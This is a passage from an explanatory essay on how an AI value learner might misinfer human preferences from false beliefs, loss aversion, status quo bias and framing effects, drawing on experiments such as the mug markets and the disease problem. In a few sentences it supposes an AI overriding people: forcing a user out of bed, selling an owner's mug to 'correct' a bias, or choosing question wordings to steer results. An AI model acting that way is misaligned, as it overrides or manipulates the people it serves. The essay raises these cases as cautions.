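People favored temptation as the explanation in the earlier experiment, where they knew that the diner had accurate information and they had seen signs that the diner preferred the cafe. An observer's assumptions about what a person knows can therefore change which error the observer infers. These answers show how readily people think of false beliefs as an explanation, but not how often that explanation is right, since the diner was fictional.

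People also seem to recognize a goal that someone has made unreachable by mistake. Alanqary, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents Within a Bayesian Theory of Mind*, showed 18 people a character in a maze who uses up a key on the first door to a red gem without collecting the keys needed to go further. The viewers correctly concluded that the character wanted the red gem, even though they could see it was now out of reach. A noise-based learner shifted toward a yellow gem, the only one the character could still reach without keys. The character failed to plan ahead rather than holding a false belief, but the noise-based learner makes the same error in the noodle shop case by favoring goals that the person can reach.

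### How belief and value trade off

Different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behavior. Suppose one diner gives the noodle shop a 0.9 chance of being open and values noodles at 5 more than the cafe meal they would otherwise have. Trying the shop first is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5, minus the effort of the extra walk. Another diner gives the shop only a 0.45 chance but values noodles at 10 more than the cafe meal, which also comes to 4.5. Both will take the detour if the effort is less than 4.5. The noise-based formula gives them the same probability of taking it, so observing more walks of this kind won't distinguish the two diners.

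A sign showing whether the shop is open could distinguish the two diners. If both can see from the start that it is open, the first will put up with an effort of up to 5 and the second with up to 10, so only the second will make a walk that takes an effort of 7. A sign saying that the shop is closed would presumably stop both, which would show that neither wanted the walk itself, but not how much either likes noodles.

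This test assumes that the walk is equally tiring whether or not the shop is open. In a footnote to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy notes that some ways of changing a person's prior beliefs and utility function together leave the decision problem the same. She therefore suggests trying to recover only the product of the two.

Suppose we reduce the first diner's probability that the shop is open from 0.9 to 0.45, and double every utility that applies if it is open, including the disutility of walking. The probability that it is closed rises from 0.1 to 0.55, so we multiply every utility that applies in that case by 0.1/0.55, or about 0.18. The product of probability and utility is then the same as before in each case, so the altered diner makes the same choices as the original, whatever signs they see. But the altered diner finds the same walk eleven times as tiring if the shop is open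 as if it is closed. A learner can separate belief from value by ruling out such odd utility functions, but it has to assume that they are odd, because it can't infer this from the choices.

This ambiguity matters if the AI replaces the user's starting beliefs with its own, because it then needs to know the utilities separately. By Kosoy's criterion, an aligned AI maximizes the user's utility function according to the user's own beliefs. Such an AI needs only the product, even if it updates those beliefs on evidence that the user lacks.

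Even the product can leave out how much a diner loves noodles. If they are certain that the shop is closed, the product for noodles is zero regardless. An AI that then learned that the shop had reopened could not tell from the product whether to let them know.

### Scoring the diner in the real world or the imagined one

An agency-based learner has to decide in which world to score the diner's behavior. Suppose the diner is sure the noodle shop is open. Suppose also, using invented numbers, that a random walker would end up at the cafe 2 percent of the time and at the noodle shop, if it were open, 1 percent of the time.

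In the real world, nobody can get noodles, so every random policy does as well as the diner and "values noodles" scores zero. "Values the cafe" scores log2(50), or 5.6 bits. In the world the diner imagines, the shop is open and the diner stops there to eat. "Values noodles" now scores log2(100), or 6.6 bits, while "values the cafe" scores zero because the diner never reaches it. The learner gets the right answer only if it scores behavior by the person's own beliefs. It also needs to predict what the diner would have done if the shop had been open, which it might infer from seeing them try the door.

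Kosoy's ADAM measure takes prior beliefs into account, and its penalty for long descriptions rules out very elaborate ones, such as the belief that every step off the diner's actual path leads to disaster. But many false beliefs are short to describe, like "running before breakfast damages the heart." That belief would explain why a person who values running snoozes on most mornings. If the person simply likes staying in bed, the learner has mistaken a real preference for the effect of a false belief, and an AI trying to help might make them get up against their wishes.

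### Mistakes about how the world responds

The noodle shop example involves a false belief about a single fact. People can also be wrong about what their actions do, like a driver who brakes on ice as if the road were dry. Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, developed an early method for inferring such mistakes. It assumes that, apart from random noise, a person's actions are optimal for the world as they imagine it.

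The method gets around the trade-off between belief and value by starting with tasks whose goals the learner already knows. The learner looks for beliefs about what each action does that would make the person's behavior on these tasks likely, then uses those beliefs to infer what the person wants in new tasks. A single known task isn't enough, because the learner could explain any behavior by supposing that the person thinks every action leads straight to the goal. Several tasks with different goals constrain the learner more, because the same beliefs have to explain the person's behavior on all of them.

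Reddy and colleagues tested this on simulated users who moved around a grid of 49 squares with scrambled controls. A user might press a button expecting to go left and go down instead. A standard learner that assumed the users understood the controls could not work out what they wanted. Once it had the users' beliefs from the known tasks, it inferred their rewards accurately. Another learner, which tried to infer beliefs and rewards together, did better than chance but much worse than the two-step method. Reddy and colleagues link this to a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) that there is no unique way to divide a person's policy into a reward function and a way of planning.

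They also studied 12 people playing Lunar Lander, a video game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. The players crashed often and seemed to underestimate gravity. The learner inferred from their failed landings that they were playing as though the game ran more slowly than it did. A program then helped them by working out where each player expected the craft to go next and choosing the thruster that would take it there. With this help, players landed successfully more often and crashed less. Their average rating of whether the game carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25 out of 7.

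The better landings are only weak evidence that the inferred beliefs were correct. The help reduced the craft's average speed by 30 percent, which might make the game easier for anyone. Reddy and colleagues also acknowledge that people may understand how something works but plan with a simpler version because the real one is too complex. In that case, telling the players about gravity would not help them much.

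Reddy and colleagues also tested the method's ability to discover unknown preferences only in simulation, not with people. Their models of the players' beliefs about the game had at most seven parameters, and they say that larger models would need better ways of ruling out wrong answers. Modeling a person's beliefs about medicine or money would take far more parameters. In everyday choices, a designer also rarely knows in advance exactly what someone wants.

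### Users who misperceive results

The Lunar Lander players could see that they had crashed, but if someone misperceives the results of their choices, experience may never correct their beliefs. Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether an AI could detect such misperceptions by watching what the person chooses.

The user chooses repeatedly among options that succeed with fixed but unknown probabilities. For example, they might check one of two weather apps each morning, one right on 70 percent of days and the other on 40 percent. They update their beliefs about each app by Bayes' rule. To choose, they draw a random success rate for each app from their current beliefs and pick the app with the higher draw. This rule, called Thompson sampling, makes them try both apps at first and settle on one as they become more confident.

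The user's only fault is in what they notice. They register a real success as a success with probability u, and a real failure as a success with probability v. An option that succeeds with probability μ therefore appears to succeed with probability

ν = u·μ + v·(1 − μ)

With u = 0.8 and v = 0.2, the apps seem to the biased user to be right on 62 and 44 percent of days. An unbiased user whose apps really were right that often would, on average, see the same pattern of successes and failures. If both users start with the same beliefs, they update them in the same way and have the same chance of making any given series of choices. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only the choices can do no better than guess which user is biased, however long they watch.

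Here the biased user still prefers the better app, and a learner would only underestimate the difference between the two. But with u = 0.3 and v = 0.8, one of the distortions that Biechy and colleagues simulated, the better app would seem right on 45 percent of days and the worse one on 60 percent. The user would tend to settle on the worse app, and the learner would infer a preference for forecasts that are usually wrong.

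In the simulations, statistical classifiers that saw only the choices were correct about 50 percent of the time, as the proof predicts. An observer who also saw the real outcomes could tell the users apart. That would be easy with weather apps, since anyone can check whether it rained, but it is harder when the AI has no independent way of knowing how a choice turned out.

### Deliberate failures as a test

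Biechy and colleagues also model confirmation bias, in which users are more likely to register an option's failures as successes the more confident they are in it. They prove that such a user can get stuck on an inferior option forever. In one simulation, the four options succeeded 50, 80, 60 and 30 percent of the time, and users began with high expectations for the first. They got stuck on it in 1,824 of 4,000 runs.

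An observer can expose this bias by deliberately making the user's favorite option fail. An unbiased user soon gives up on it, while a confident user with confirmation bias explains the failures away and keeps choosing it. In one simulated setting, an observer who could also dictate the user's choices identified the type of user with 95 percent accuracy after 16 rounds. An observer who had to wait for the user to choose the option needed 27 rounds, but unbiased users went through about 10 forced failures instead of 16.

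This test doesn't work for every fixed distortion. If u = 0.8 and v = 0, the user overlooks some successes but registers every failure correctly, as an unbiased user would. Biechy and colleagues prove that no number of forced failures will distinguish the two. If v is 0.2, the user registers one forced failure in five as a success, so the test could provide some evidence. How much evidence it would provide and which interventions would work best are open questions.

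The results depend on users learning and choosing as the model describes. Real people might keep choosing a failing option out of habit, or because they like something else about it, such as an app's cartoon clouds. The test could misclassify that affection as bias. It is also unknown whether an observer could detect confirmation bias without intervening, because the proof that choices reveal nothing covers only fixed distortions.

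Researchers also could not use the test on real people as it stands. Biechy and colleagues expect that 16 failures in a row would frustrate users or drive them away, and they say fabricating outcomes should be strictly prohibited. They recommend low-stakes tests that people have agreed to, with verifiable counter-evidence. Such tests would also need an observer that can interpret the results. They tried a small language model, Qwen3-4B, in this role. Its verdicts were no better than chance when it was given only the choices, and about 68 percent accurate after a long series of forced failures.

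### When telling the person is enough

It is often simpler to tell the person the truth and watch what they do. If the man puts down his glass on hearing that it contains petrol, a learner can reject the idea that he likes petrol. If he then asks where the gin is, the learner also has evidence that he wanted gin.

A false belief is easy to discount in this way if the person can check the facts, trusts whoever corrects them and doesn't mind having been wrong. The correction also has to change only the belief. If it embarrasses the diner so much that they go home hungry, their behavior no longer shows what they wanted to eat.

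People are harder to correct when they have a stake in the belief. Imagine a man with high blood pressure who takes a useless herbal remedy that his family has sold for three generations. His doctor shows him trials in which it didn't work, but he keeps taking it. He may reject the evidence because accepting it would mean that his parents sold people something worthless. Or he may accept it privately and take the remedy out of loyalty. Williams counts personal loyalties among the things that can give someone a reason to act, so in that case taking the remedy would reflect something the man really values. The learner can't tell from his reaction which explanation is right.

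The learner might find out more from a choice in which the belief matters but loyalty matters less. If the man's daughter develops dangerously high blood pressure and he makes sure she gets a prescription, he probably doesn't believe in the remedy. If he gives her the remedy instead, he probably does, and the learner has good reason to treat his own use of it as a mistake about how to stay healthy.

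A learner shouldn't assume that everyone who rejects its advice is mistaken. Williams discusses a person who needs medicine but persistently and persuasively denies any interest in staying healthy. Williams thinks it would be wrong to say that such indifference always rests on a false belief, even if we suspect that the person must want to be well at some level. The user may also be right about the facts, and Biechy and colleagues say any test for bias must allow for that. An AI that treated every rejected correction as a sign of bias would have trouble discovering that its own information was wrong.

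## Loss aversion: mug owners who will not trade

A student who has just received a free coffee mug may refuse to sell it for $5, while another student who likes the mug just as much would rather have $4 than the mug. Neither is wrong about the mug, so a false belief can't explain the difference. The usual explanation is loss aversion, the tendency to give losses more weight than gains of the same size. People measure gains and losses from a reference point, the situation they treat as their starting position. The owner's reference point includes the mug, so selling it feels like a loss. Researchers disagree about whether loss aversion is an error and how common it is.

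### Markets for mugs

In *Experimental Tests of the Endowment Effect and the Coase Theorem*, Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1990) gave Cornell mugs, which cost $6 at the campus bookstore, to every other student in a class of 44. The owners marked the prices at which they would sell, and the other students marked the prices at which they would buy. Seating alone decided who got a mug, so the owners should have liked mugs no more than the others did, and about 11 of the 22 mugs should have changed hands. The researchers ran the market four times and carried out the trades from one randomly chosen round. The four rounds produced only 4, 1, 2 and 2 trades. The median owner wanted $5.25, while the median buyer offered between $2.25 and $2.75.

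The same students had first traded tokens that the experimenters would exchange for cash. Theory predicted 11 trades in each of three rounds, and the students made 12, 11 and 10. Confusion about the rules or the effort of trading therefore can't explain their reluctance to trade mugs. Haggling can't explain it either. In another experiment, a random draw set the price, so nobody could gain by misstating what a mug was worth to them, and owners still asked for $5.75 when buyers offered $2.25.

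Another experiment added a group of choosers, who did not own a mug and decided at each price whether they would rather receive a mug or the money. Owners faced the same options, since they too would leave with either a mug or cash. Yet the median owner valued the mug at $7.12 and the median chooser at $3.12. Buyers, who had to pay with their own money, offered $2.87, almost as much as the choosers, so the gap between owners and buyers came mostly from owners' reluctance to give up the mug.

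Kahneman and colleagues call owners' reluctance to trade the endowment effect. They report an experiment in which Knetsch gave one class mugs and another chocolate bars, then offered each class a swap. In the first class, 89 percent kept the mug, while in the second only 10 percent gave up their chocolate for one. In a third class, which could choose either item, 56 percent took the mug.

### How one liking produces two prices

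Prospect theory, which Kahneman and Tversky introduced in 1979, explains the gap with a value function that has a kink at the reference point. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small*, use this version:

v(x) = x^ρ if x is zero or a gain

v(x) = −λ·(−x)^ρ if x is a loss

Here x is the amount gained or lost relative to the reference point, and ρ controls how quickly the impact of additional amounts shrinks. The loss-aversion coefficient λ is the weight of a loss relative to an equal gain. A person is loss averse if λ is above 1 and loss tolerant if it is below 1.

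Suppose ρ is 1, λ is 2, and everyone likes the mug as much as they like $3.50. A chooser, for whom the mug and the money are both gains, takes the money if it is more than $3.50. For an owner, giving up the mug is a loss of 2 × 3.50 = 7, so the owner asks for $7. A buyer who treats the payment as a loss will pay only $1.75, because 2 × 1.75 equals the mug's value of 3.50. A buyer who treats it as ordinary spending will pay $3.50.

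In one of the experiments, the median prices were $7.00 for owners, $3.50 for choosers and $2.00 for buyers, which is close to what this calculation gives if buyers treat paying as a loss. The $2.87 that buyers offered in another experiment fits better if they treat paying as ordinary spending.

Loss aversion also reduces trade. If λ is 2 and only owners are affected, a mug sells only when the buyer likes it more than twice as much as the owner does. If how much people like the mugs is spread evenly between zero and some maximum, a third of the mugs would sell, compared with half without loss aversion. Kahneman and colleagues saw even less trade, about 31 percent of the number predicted without loss aversion across their first four experiments. Either λ was higher than 2 or the students differed less in how much they liked the mugs.

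### Sticking with the status quo

People also tend to stick with an existing option when it isn't a physical object. In *Status Quo Bias in Decision Making*, Samuelson and Zeckhauser (1988) asked people to imagine that they had inherited money and could invest it in a moderately risky company, a high-risk company, treasury bills or municipal bonds. People chose an option much more often when they were told that a large share of the money was already invested in it. Samuelson and Zeckhauser found the same tendency in university staff's choices of health and retirement plans. *Revisiting status quo bias*, a replication with 627 American participants, found strong support for the bias in three of four scenarios.

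Loss aversion could produce this pattern, because the advantages people lose by switching weigh more than the ones they gain. But people may also stay put for other reasons, as a study of retirement saving shows. In *The Power of Suggestion*, Madrian and Shea (2001) examined a large American company that stopped requiring employees to sign up for its savings plan and instead enrolled them automatically unless they opted out. The plan's financial terms stayed the same, but participation among new employees more than doubled, according to Chicago Booth's *Savings in America*. Many of them also kept the default contribution rate and fund, which few earlier employees had chosen, and so missed some of the money their employer would have added.

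Madrian and Shea attribute this partly to inertia and partly to employees who took the default as investment advice. Employees in the second group accepted the default because they believed the company knew what was good for them, so their choice doesn't reveal how much they want to save. A learner would need to find out whether they would choose the same rate without that belief.

### What the learners would infer

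A noise-based learner that ignores ownership treats each refusal to trade as evidence that the person prefers the item they kept. With β set to 1, the students who started with mugs appear to value a mug 2.09 more than a chocolate bar. Those who started with chocolate appear to value a mug 2.20 less than a chocolate bar, and those who had a free choice appear to value it 0.24 more. The learner would also infer that employees who joined the company after the change care much more about saving than those who joined before it.

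These mistakes could be expensive. If an assistant learns that someone won't sell their mug for less than $7, it might buy them a second one for $6 and count this as a bargain, even though the owner might have been willing to pay only $3 for the first.

An agency-based learner is more likely to detect the pattern, but it could treat the pattern itself as a value. Suppose someone receives a mug five times and a chocolate bar five times, and refuses to swap each time. If a random policy flips a coin for each choice, "values keeping what they have" scores 10 bits, because only one of the 1,024 possible sequences of choices does as well. "Values mugs" and "values chocolate" score only 0.68 bits each. All three are short to describe, so the complexity penalty does little to narrow the gap.

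An AI that served this inferred value would leave employees in whatever pension fund they started with, even if they would be glad to have a better one. Kosoy's ADAM measure would not lead to this inference here, because "never swap" is an even shorter program than the goal it serves. The measure might lead to it for someone who keeps an old phone contract by skillfully contesting every change the company tries to make.

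### Separating ownership from liking

The experiments with mugs and chocolate suggest a simple explicit error model. Let d be how much more a person likes the mug than the chocolate, and let k be a bonus for whichever object they already own. With β still set to 1, the two classes of owners give

d + k = 2.09

d − k = −2.20

so d is −0.05 and k is 2.14. On this account, the students liked the two objects about equally and nearly all their apparent enthusiasm came from ownership. The model predicts that 49 percent of the students with a free choice would take the mug. The actual figure, 56 percent of 55 students, is within the range that chance would produce.

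This works because the students did not choose what they started with. In ordinary life, people tend to own mugs because they like them. An owner who asks for $7 may value the mug at $7 and have a λ of 1, or value it at $3.50 and have a λ of 2. To tell which, a learner would need either cases where people did not choose what they own, such as gifts, prizes or defaults, or a record of what the owner was willing to pay beforehand.

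People also differ in how they weigh losses. Campos-Mercade, Goette and colleagues (2026), in *De Gustibus and Disputes about Reference Dependence*, estimated λ for 1,024 people in Bonn. Each person found one of two objects in their cubicle, such as a USB stick or a set of erasable pens, and reported how much they liked and wanted both and which they would rather keep. In the model, a person who holds X is more likely to prefer it to Y the larger the value of

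(1 + λ)·X − 2·Y

where X and Y stand for how much people like each object. The 1 and one of the two Ys represent ordinary liking, and the rest represents the pain of losing X and the pleasure of gaining Y. If λ is 1, ownership makes no difference. The estimated average was 1.49, with 76 percent of people loss averse and 24 percent giving gains more weight than losses.

The model assumes that everyone has the same relative liking for the two objects, because three answers per person are too few to estimate differences in both liking and λ. Someone who loves USB sticks will therefore look loss averse if given one. Campos-Mercade and colleagues checked this by giving everyone a second object from a different pair and offering a real swap. Among participants who were free to keep the second object, those with a higher estimated λ were less likely to accept the swap, which liking USB sticks would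 not explain.

### Finding the reference point

A learner also has to model what people count as a loss. A shopkeeper doesn't feel a loss when they sell a mug, and Kahneman and colleagues expect no endowment effect for goods held for resale. The wording of an offer can also move the reference point.

In Botond Köszegi and Matthew Rabin's theory, the reference point is what people expect to have, which may differ from what they have now. Campos-Mercade and colleagues tested this by telling some participants that they had a 50 percent chance of having to swap their second object whatever they decided. If the reference point is the object in front of them, this risk should not affect their choice. But if expectations matter, people who try to keep their object expect that they might end up with either one, and will be partly disappointed whichever they get. They can avoid this by agreeing to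 swap, which makes the outcome certain. Loss-averse people should therefore swap more often when a swap might be forced, and people who give gains more weight than losses should swap less often.

On average, about 38 percent chose to swap with or without the risk, but people with different λs reacted in opposite ways. According to the fitted model, the risk lowered the chance of swapping from 44 to 32 percent for someone with a λ of 1 and raised it from 30 to 40 percent for someone with a λ of 2. This is evidence that expectations matter, though the theory predicts no change at a λ of 1, and the observed effect changed sign at about 1.5. Campos-Mercade and colleagues think that current possession and limited attention may also play a part.

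A learner that assumed everyone was equally loss averse would have measured only the average and could have wrongly rejected expectations as a reference point. A person's loss-aversion coefficient, λ, also may not carry over from one task to another. In a second experiment with 500 students, λ estimated from how much work they would do for uncertain pay correlated at only 0.09 with λ estimated from their choices between lotteries.

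### The reversal test

Bostrom and Ord (2006), in *The Reversal Test*, suggest a way to detect an unjustified attachment to the status quo. When someone thinks increasing some quantity would be bad, the test is to ask whether decreasing it would be good. If they think both would be bad, they should explain why the present amount is the best. Most possible amounts are not the best, so it would be a coincidence if the current one were.

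Bostrom and Ord cite a survey of electricity customers in California, some of whom had much more reliable service than others. All of them chose among six combinations of reliability and price. Of those with reliable service, 60.2 percent preferred to keep it and 5.7 percent preferred the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Of those with unreliable service, 58.3 percent preferred to keep it and 5.8 percent preferred the other group's service. Unless the groups had very different needs, many of these customers would probably have preferred the other service if they had started with it.

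A person can pass the test by giving a good reason not to change. One such reason is the difficulty of switching. Bostrom and Ord mention that the United States might be right to keep its old units of measurement even if the metric system is better. Another reason is the risk that a change could do much more harm than good. A learner that watches someone stay in the same health plan should therefore find out how many hours of paperwork a switch would take before concluding that the person is biased.

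Bostrom and Ord also propose a double reversal test, which takes these costs and risks into account. They devised it for the debate about enhancing human intelligence. In their example, a poison in the water is about to make everyone less intelligent, and a permanent gene therapy would exactly offset the damage. Most people would accept the therapy. Years later the poison disappears, and everyone will become more intelligent than they originally were unless someone prevents it. If preventing it seems absurd, that is a reason to think the therapy would have been good even without the poison.

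A learner could ask a similar question of someone who saves 5 percent of their pay and rejects both 4 and 6 percent. Suppose their employer cut its own contribution by one percentage point and they raised theirs to 6 percent to make up for it. If the employer later reversed the cut, would the person want to go back to 5 percent? If not, they probably had no good reason to reject 6 percent. The learner should ask for a considered answer and not just watch what the person does, because they might stay at 6 percent out of the same inertia that kept them at 5.

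### How common loss aversion is

*Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion* (Brown, Imai and colleagues, 2024) combined 607 estimates from 150 articles and found an average loss aversion coefficient (λ) of 1.955, with a 95 percent interval of 1.82 to 2.10. Other reviews give lower figures. Healthcare Economist's *Kahneman and Tversky’s Prospect Theory posit that individuals have loss aversion* (2024) lists estimates of 1.31 from 17 studies of lotteries, and 1.49 and 1.73 from 33 studies of consumer choice. *Prospect theory’s loss aversion is robust to stake size* (2023) reports values between 1.25 and 1.45.

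Many of these studies used students, who may not be typical. Chapman and colleagues offered people an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a bet that loses money on average. It was accepted by 28 percent of students and 60 percent of a representative sample of Americans. Economists had predicted about 30 percent for both groups. Across three representative samples, Chapman and colleagues classified between 47 and 57 percent of people as loss tolerant. These people were more likely to have gambled recently and to have suffered a financial shock, so loss tolerance is not obviously more rational than loss aversion.

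A learner that assumed a λ of 2 for everyone could therefore introduce new errors. Suppose a loss-tolerant owner with a λ of 0.8 likes a mug as much as $5 and asks for $4. The learner would halve the asking price and conclude the mug is worth $2 to the owner. An AI that tried to correct the owner's supposed bias might then sell the mug for $3.

Gal and Rucker argue in *The Loss of Loss Aversion* (2017) that researchers have kept believing in loss aversion despite evidence against it. In his Scientific American article *Why the Most Important Idea in Behavioral Decision-Making Is a Fallacy*, Gal writes that people have no general tendency to avoid losses more vigorously than they pursue gains. For example, he says price increases do not affect consumers more than price cuts do.

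In one test that critics cite, owners state how much they would pay to keep their mug. If λ is 2, they should pay twice as much as other people would pay to get one, whether or not paying counts as a loss. According to Undark's *Among Social Scientists, a Vigorous Debate Over Loss Aversion*, owners and non-owners gave similar values. This suggests that something other than loss aversion may keep owners from selling. It could be inertia, since an owner who does nothing normally keeps the mug, whereas in this test both groups have to pay to have a mug.

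Simonson and Kivetz (2018), in *Bringing (Contingent) Loss Aversion Down to Earth*, consider Gal and Rucker's conclusion overstated but their overall message worthwhile. The evidence seems to show that many people are loss averse in many situations, but a value learner should estimate how loss averse a particular person is in a particular kind of choice. The evidence that mug owners show the endowment effect is stronger than the evidence for why they do.

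### Whether the loss should count

Even an exact estimate of λ would not show whether a value learner should discount it. Kahneman and colleagues deny that the endowment effect is a mistake and describe loss aversion as one of the "fundamental characteristics of preferences". Their evidence is that the gap between buying and selling prices did not shrink systematically over four or five rounds of trading. *Does exposure to losses intensify loss aversion* (2026), a study of a competitive retail industry, even found that loss aversion increased with market experience. But persistence is weak evidence that a choice reflects a person's values, since people can keep hitting snooze for years and still regret it.

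A better argument is that losses may hurt. If giving up the mug makes the owner miserable, that misery is as real as the pleasure of drinking from it. In Köszegi and Rabin's theory, a person's utility depends on feelings of gain and loss as well as on what they consume.

Reck and Seibold (2023), in *The Welfare Economics of Reference Dependence*, make the disagreement explicit with a number π:

welfare = ordinary utility + π × (utility from gains and losses)

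Setting π to 1 treats the feelings of gain and loss as part of what is good for the person, and setting it to 0 treats them as a bias. Suppose an AI can sell the mug of the owner who likes it as much as $3.50 and has a λ of 2. Selling it for $5 leaves the owner $1.50 better off if the extra pain of losing the mug doesn't count. If it does, the owner loses another $3.50 and ends up $2 worse off. The owner makes the same choices whether π is 0 or 1, and Reck and Seibold call the choice of π a normative judgment.

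Some decisions do not depend on π. Reck and Seibold studied German workers, many of whom retire exactly at the official "normal" age. In a simple model of loss aversion, raising that age by a year helps them whether their feelings of loss count or are a bias. If the feelings count, workers benefit from comparing their years of leisure with a lower standard, and if the feelings are a bias, workers benefit from retiring closer to the age that is best for them. But the effect of paying people to retire later depends strongly on π.

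By the same logic, an AI could help the mug's owner on either view by getting them to think of the mug as borrowed. This is worrying because it would also justify an AI that lowered people's expectations of everything. Reck and Seibold acknowledge that their simple model, taken at face value, implies setting the retirement age as high as possible. They show that this result can change if people also have a reference point for how much they consume.

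Whether reluctance to trade is an error or a preference may also depend on the possession. Bostrom and Ord, who are otherwise suspicious of the status quo, allow that people may quickly become attached to a mug and that this need not be irrational. Such attachment seems less likely with a hypothetical municipal bond.

An observer could get some evidence by asking people who gave up a mug whether they missed it a week later. Bostrom and Ord cite research showing that people overestimate how long their emotional reactions will last. If the owners who asked for $7 hardly missed their mugs, much of that price came from a wrong prediction about their own feelings, which a learner could discount like any other false belief. If they still missed them, the learner would have a reason to count the loss.

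## Framing effects: one disease problem in two wordings

Wording alone can change what people count as a loss. Tversky and Kahneman (1981), in *The Framing of Decisions and the Psychology of Choice*, mention that the credit-card industry wanted shops to call the difference between cash and card prices a cash discount rather than a card surcharge. Customers pay the same either way, but they mind forgoing a discount less than paying a surcharge. A frame is a way of presenting a choice that does not change the outcomes on offer.

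Their best-known example asks people to imagine a disease that will kill 600 people if nobody acts. Of 152 students, 72 percent preferred a program that would save 200 people for certain to one with a one-in-three chance of saving all 600 and a two-in-three chance of saving nobody. Another 155 students chose between the same two programs described in terms of deaths. In this version, 400 people would die under the first program, and the second had a one-in-three chance that nobody would die and a two-in-three chance that all 600 would. Only 22 percent of them chose the certain option. The prospect-theory formula predicts the reversal if ρ is below 1, because saving 200 people then counts for more than a third as much as saving 600, and 400 deaths count for more than two-thirds as much as 600.

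The effect has held up well, though it is usually smaller than in the original study. Rachev, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Replicating the Disease framing problem during the 2020 COVID-19 pandemic*, analyzed answers from 88,181 people in 47 countries. The gain wording multiplied the odds of choosing the certain option by about 3.5, compared with about 9 in the original study and 3 in a large replication before the pandemic. According to *COVIDiSTRESS Global Survey dataset on psychological and behavioural consequences*, which describes the same survey, 66 percent chose the certain option with the gain wording and 37 percent with the loss wording. The gap varied by country, from 68 versus 27 percent in Australia to 54 versus 35 percent in the Czech Republic.

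### How the mix of wordings changes the answer

A noise-based learner that ignores the wording treats every answer as evidence about the same two options. If it sees both wordings equally often, 47 percent of the original students' answers favor the certain option. With β set to 1, the learner infers that the certain option is worth 0.12 less to them than the gamble. If 80 percent of the questions use the gain wording, the share rises to 62 percent, and the certain option seems to be worth 0.49 more than the gamble. The inferred preference switches from the gamble to the certain option when the gain wording's share of the questions passes 56 percent.

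The taste for risk that a value learner infers therefore depends on how often each wording appears in its data. A learner trained on replies to fundraising letters, which tend to mention lives saved, might infer that people are cautious, while one trained on reactions to casualty reports might infer that they like to gamble. An AI that wrote the questions itself could get either result without saying anything false.

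If the learner records the wording, it can fit the kind of model that separated ownership from liking in the mug experiments. Let d be the advantage of the certain option, and suppose that the gain wording adds k to it and the loss wording subtracts k. Then

d + k = 0.94

d − k = −1.27

so d is −0.16 and k is 1.11. This estimate no longer depends on the mix, but it assumes that the two wordings push equally hard. If only the loss wording distorts people's choices, d is 0.94, and if only the gain wording does, d is −1.27. With mugs, a third class that owned nothing provided a check. A neutral wording could do the same here, but it is hard to be sure that any wording is neutral. Even a text that gives both the 200 survivors and the 400 deaths has to mention one of them first.

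### A utility function that depends on words

Suppose one person answers ten such questions in each wording, always taking the certain option when outcomes are described as lives saved and always gambling when they are described as deaths. If random policies flip a coin for each answer, an agency-based learner assigns 0.77 bits each to "values certainty" and "values gambling". It assigns 20 bits to a utility function that rewards certainty in the lives-saved wording and gambling in the deaths wording.

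That utility function takes longer to describe, so whether the learner accepts it depends on the length of the record. Suppose the extra clause about wording takes 10 bits. After ten questions, five in each wording, the utility function that depends on words fits the answers better by only 9.3 bits, so the learner rejects it. The learner then has to treat half the answers as failures to pursue a single goal, but it can't tell whether that goal is certainty or gambling, because the answers support both equally. After twelve questions the advantage in fit is 11.3 bits, more than the extra clause takes, and the learner infers that the person cares about the words.

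The mix of wordings can mislead this learner too. If sixteen of the twenty questions use the gain wording, "values certainty" scores 7.4 bits and "values gambling" scores almost nothing. As with the refusals to swap mugs and chocolate, Kosoy's ADAM measure would be low for all of these candidates.

A designer could prevent the learner from inferring a preference for certain wordings by describing outcomes only in terms of who lives and who dies. The learner would then have to treat every reversal as an error, however many there were. That seems right for the disease problem, where an AI serving a utility function that included wording would let the phrasing of a press release decide which program to adopt. It would be too strict as a general rule, because wording can sometimes affect how well a person's life goes. Tversky and Kahneman point out that a loss may feel different if people think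 of it as something given up for a benefit.

### Rankings that hold in every frame

Economists have looked for ways to learn from choices without deciding which frame is right. Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, rank one option above another only if the person never chooses the second when the first is available, whatever the frame. If someone's choice reverses between the two wordings of the disease problem, neither program ranks above the other. A program certain to save 300 people would presumably still rank above one certain to save 200, because the person would choose it in both wordings.

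Bernheim and Rangel prove that these rankings never contain cycles and that any other rule that never overrules a person's choices ranks fewer options.

They argue for leaving the wording out of the description of the options, because if every detail of a decision were part of what the person chose, no option would appear in more than one decision, and past choices would be no guide to new ones. They suggest asking whether a feature stays the same when someone else does the choosing. A car is red whoever picks it, so a helper can sensibly ask which color the person would pick. The wording of a question fails this test, because the person never reads the question if an AI decides for them.

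The drawback is that many options may remain unranked, including some with an obvious order. Tversky and Kahneman asked students to choose between a sure gain of $240 and a 25 percent chance of $1,000, and at the same time between a sure loss of $750 and a 75 percent chance of losing $1,000. Seventy-three percent chose the sure gain and the risky loss, while 3 percent chose the opposite pair. Combined, the popular pair gives a 25 percent chance of winning $240 and a 75 percent chance of losing $760. The unpopular pair gives the same chances of winning $250 and losing $750. When 86 other people saw these totals, all preferred the unpopular pair.

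Bernheim and Rangel's rule would not rank these pairs for someone who switched in this way, because the person chose each of them in some frame. They allow an analyst to exclude choices made in confusing or manipulative conditions, but ask for an explicit justification. One is easy to give here, since the second pair is $10 better whatever happens. The disease problem has no comparable justification, and Tversky and Kahneman say it is not obvious which of the two preferences people should give up. They compare the problem to a walk on which two mountain peaks seem to swap heights. The walker knows that some of these impressions are wrong because the mountains have true heights, but there may be no true preference behind people's choices in the disease problem.

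### People who choose the same way in both wordings

Many people would choose the same option under either wording. Goldin and Reck (2018), in *Revealed Preference Analysis with Framing Effects*, use these people to infer preferences, even when each person sees only one frame. They assume that these people prefer the option they would choose in both frames, and that a frame pushes everyone it affects in the same direction. The groups that see each frame must also be alike, which random assignment would ensure.

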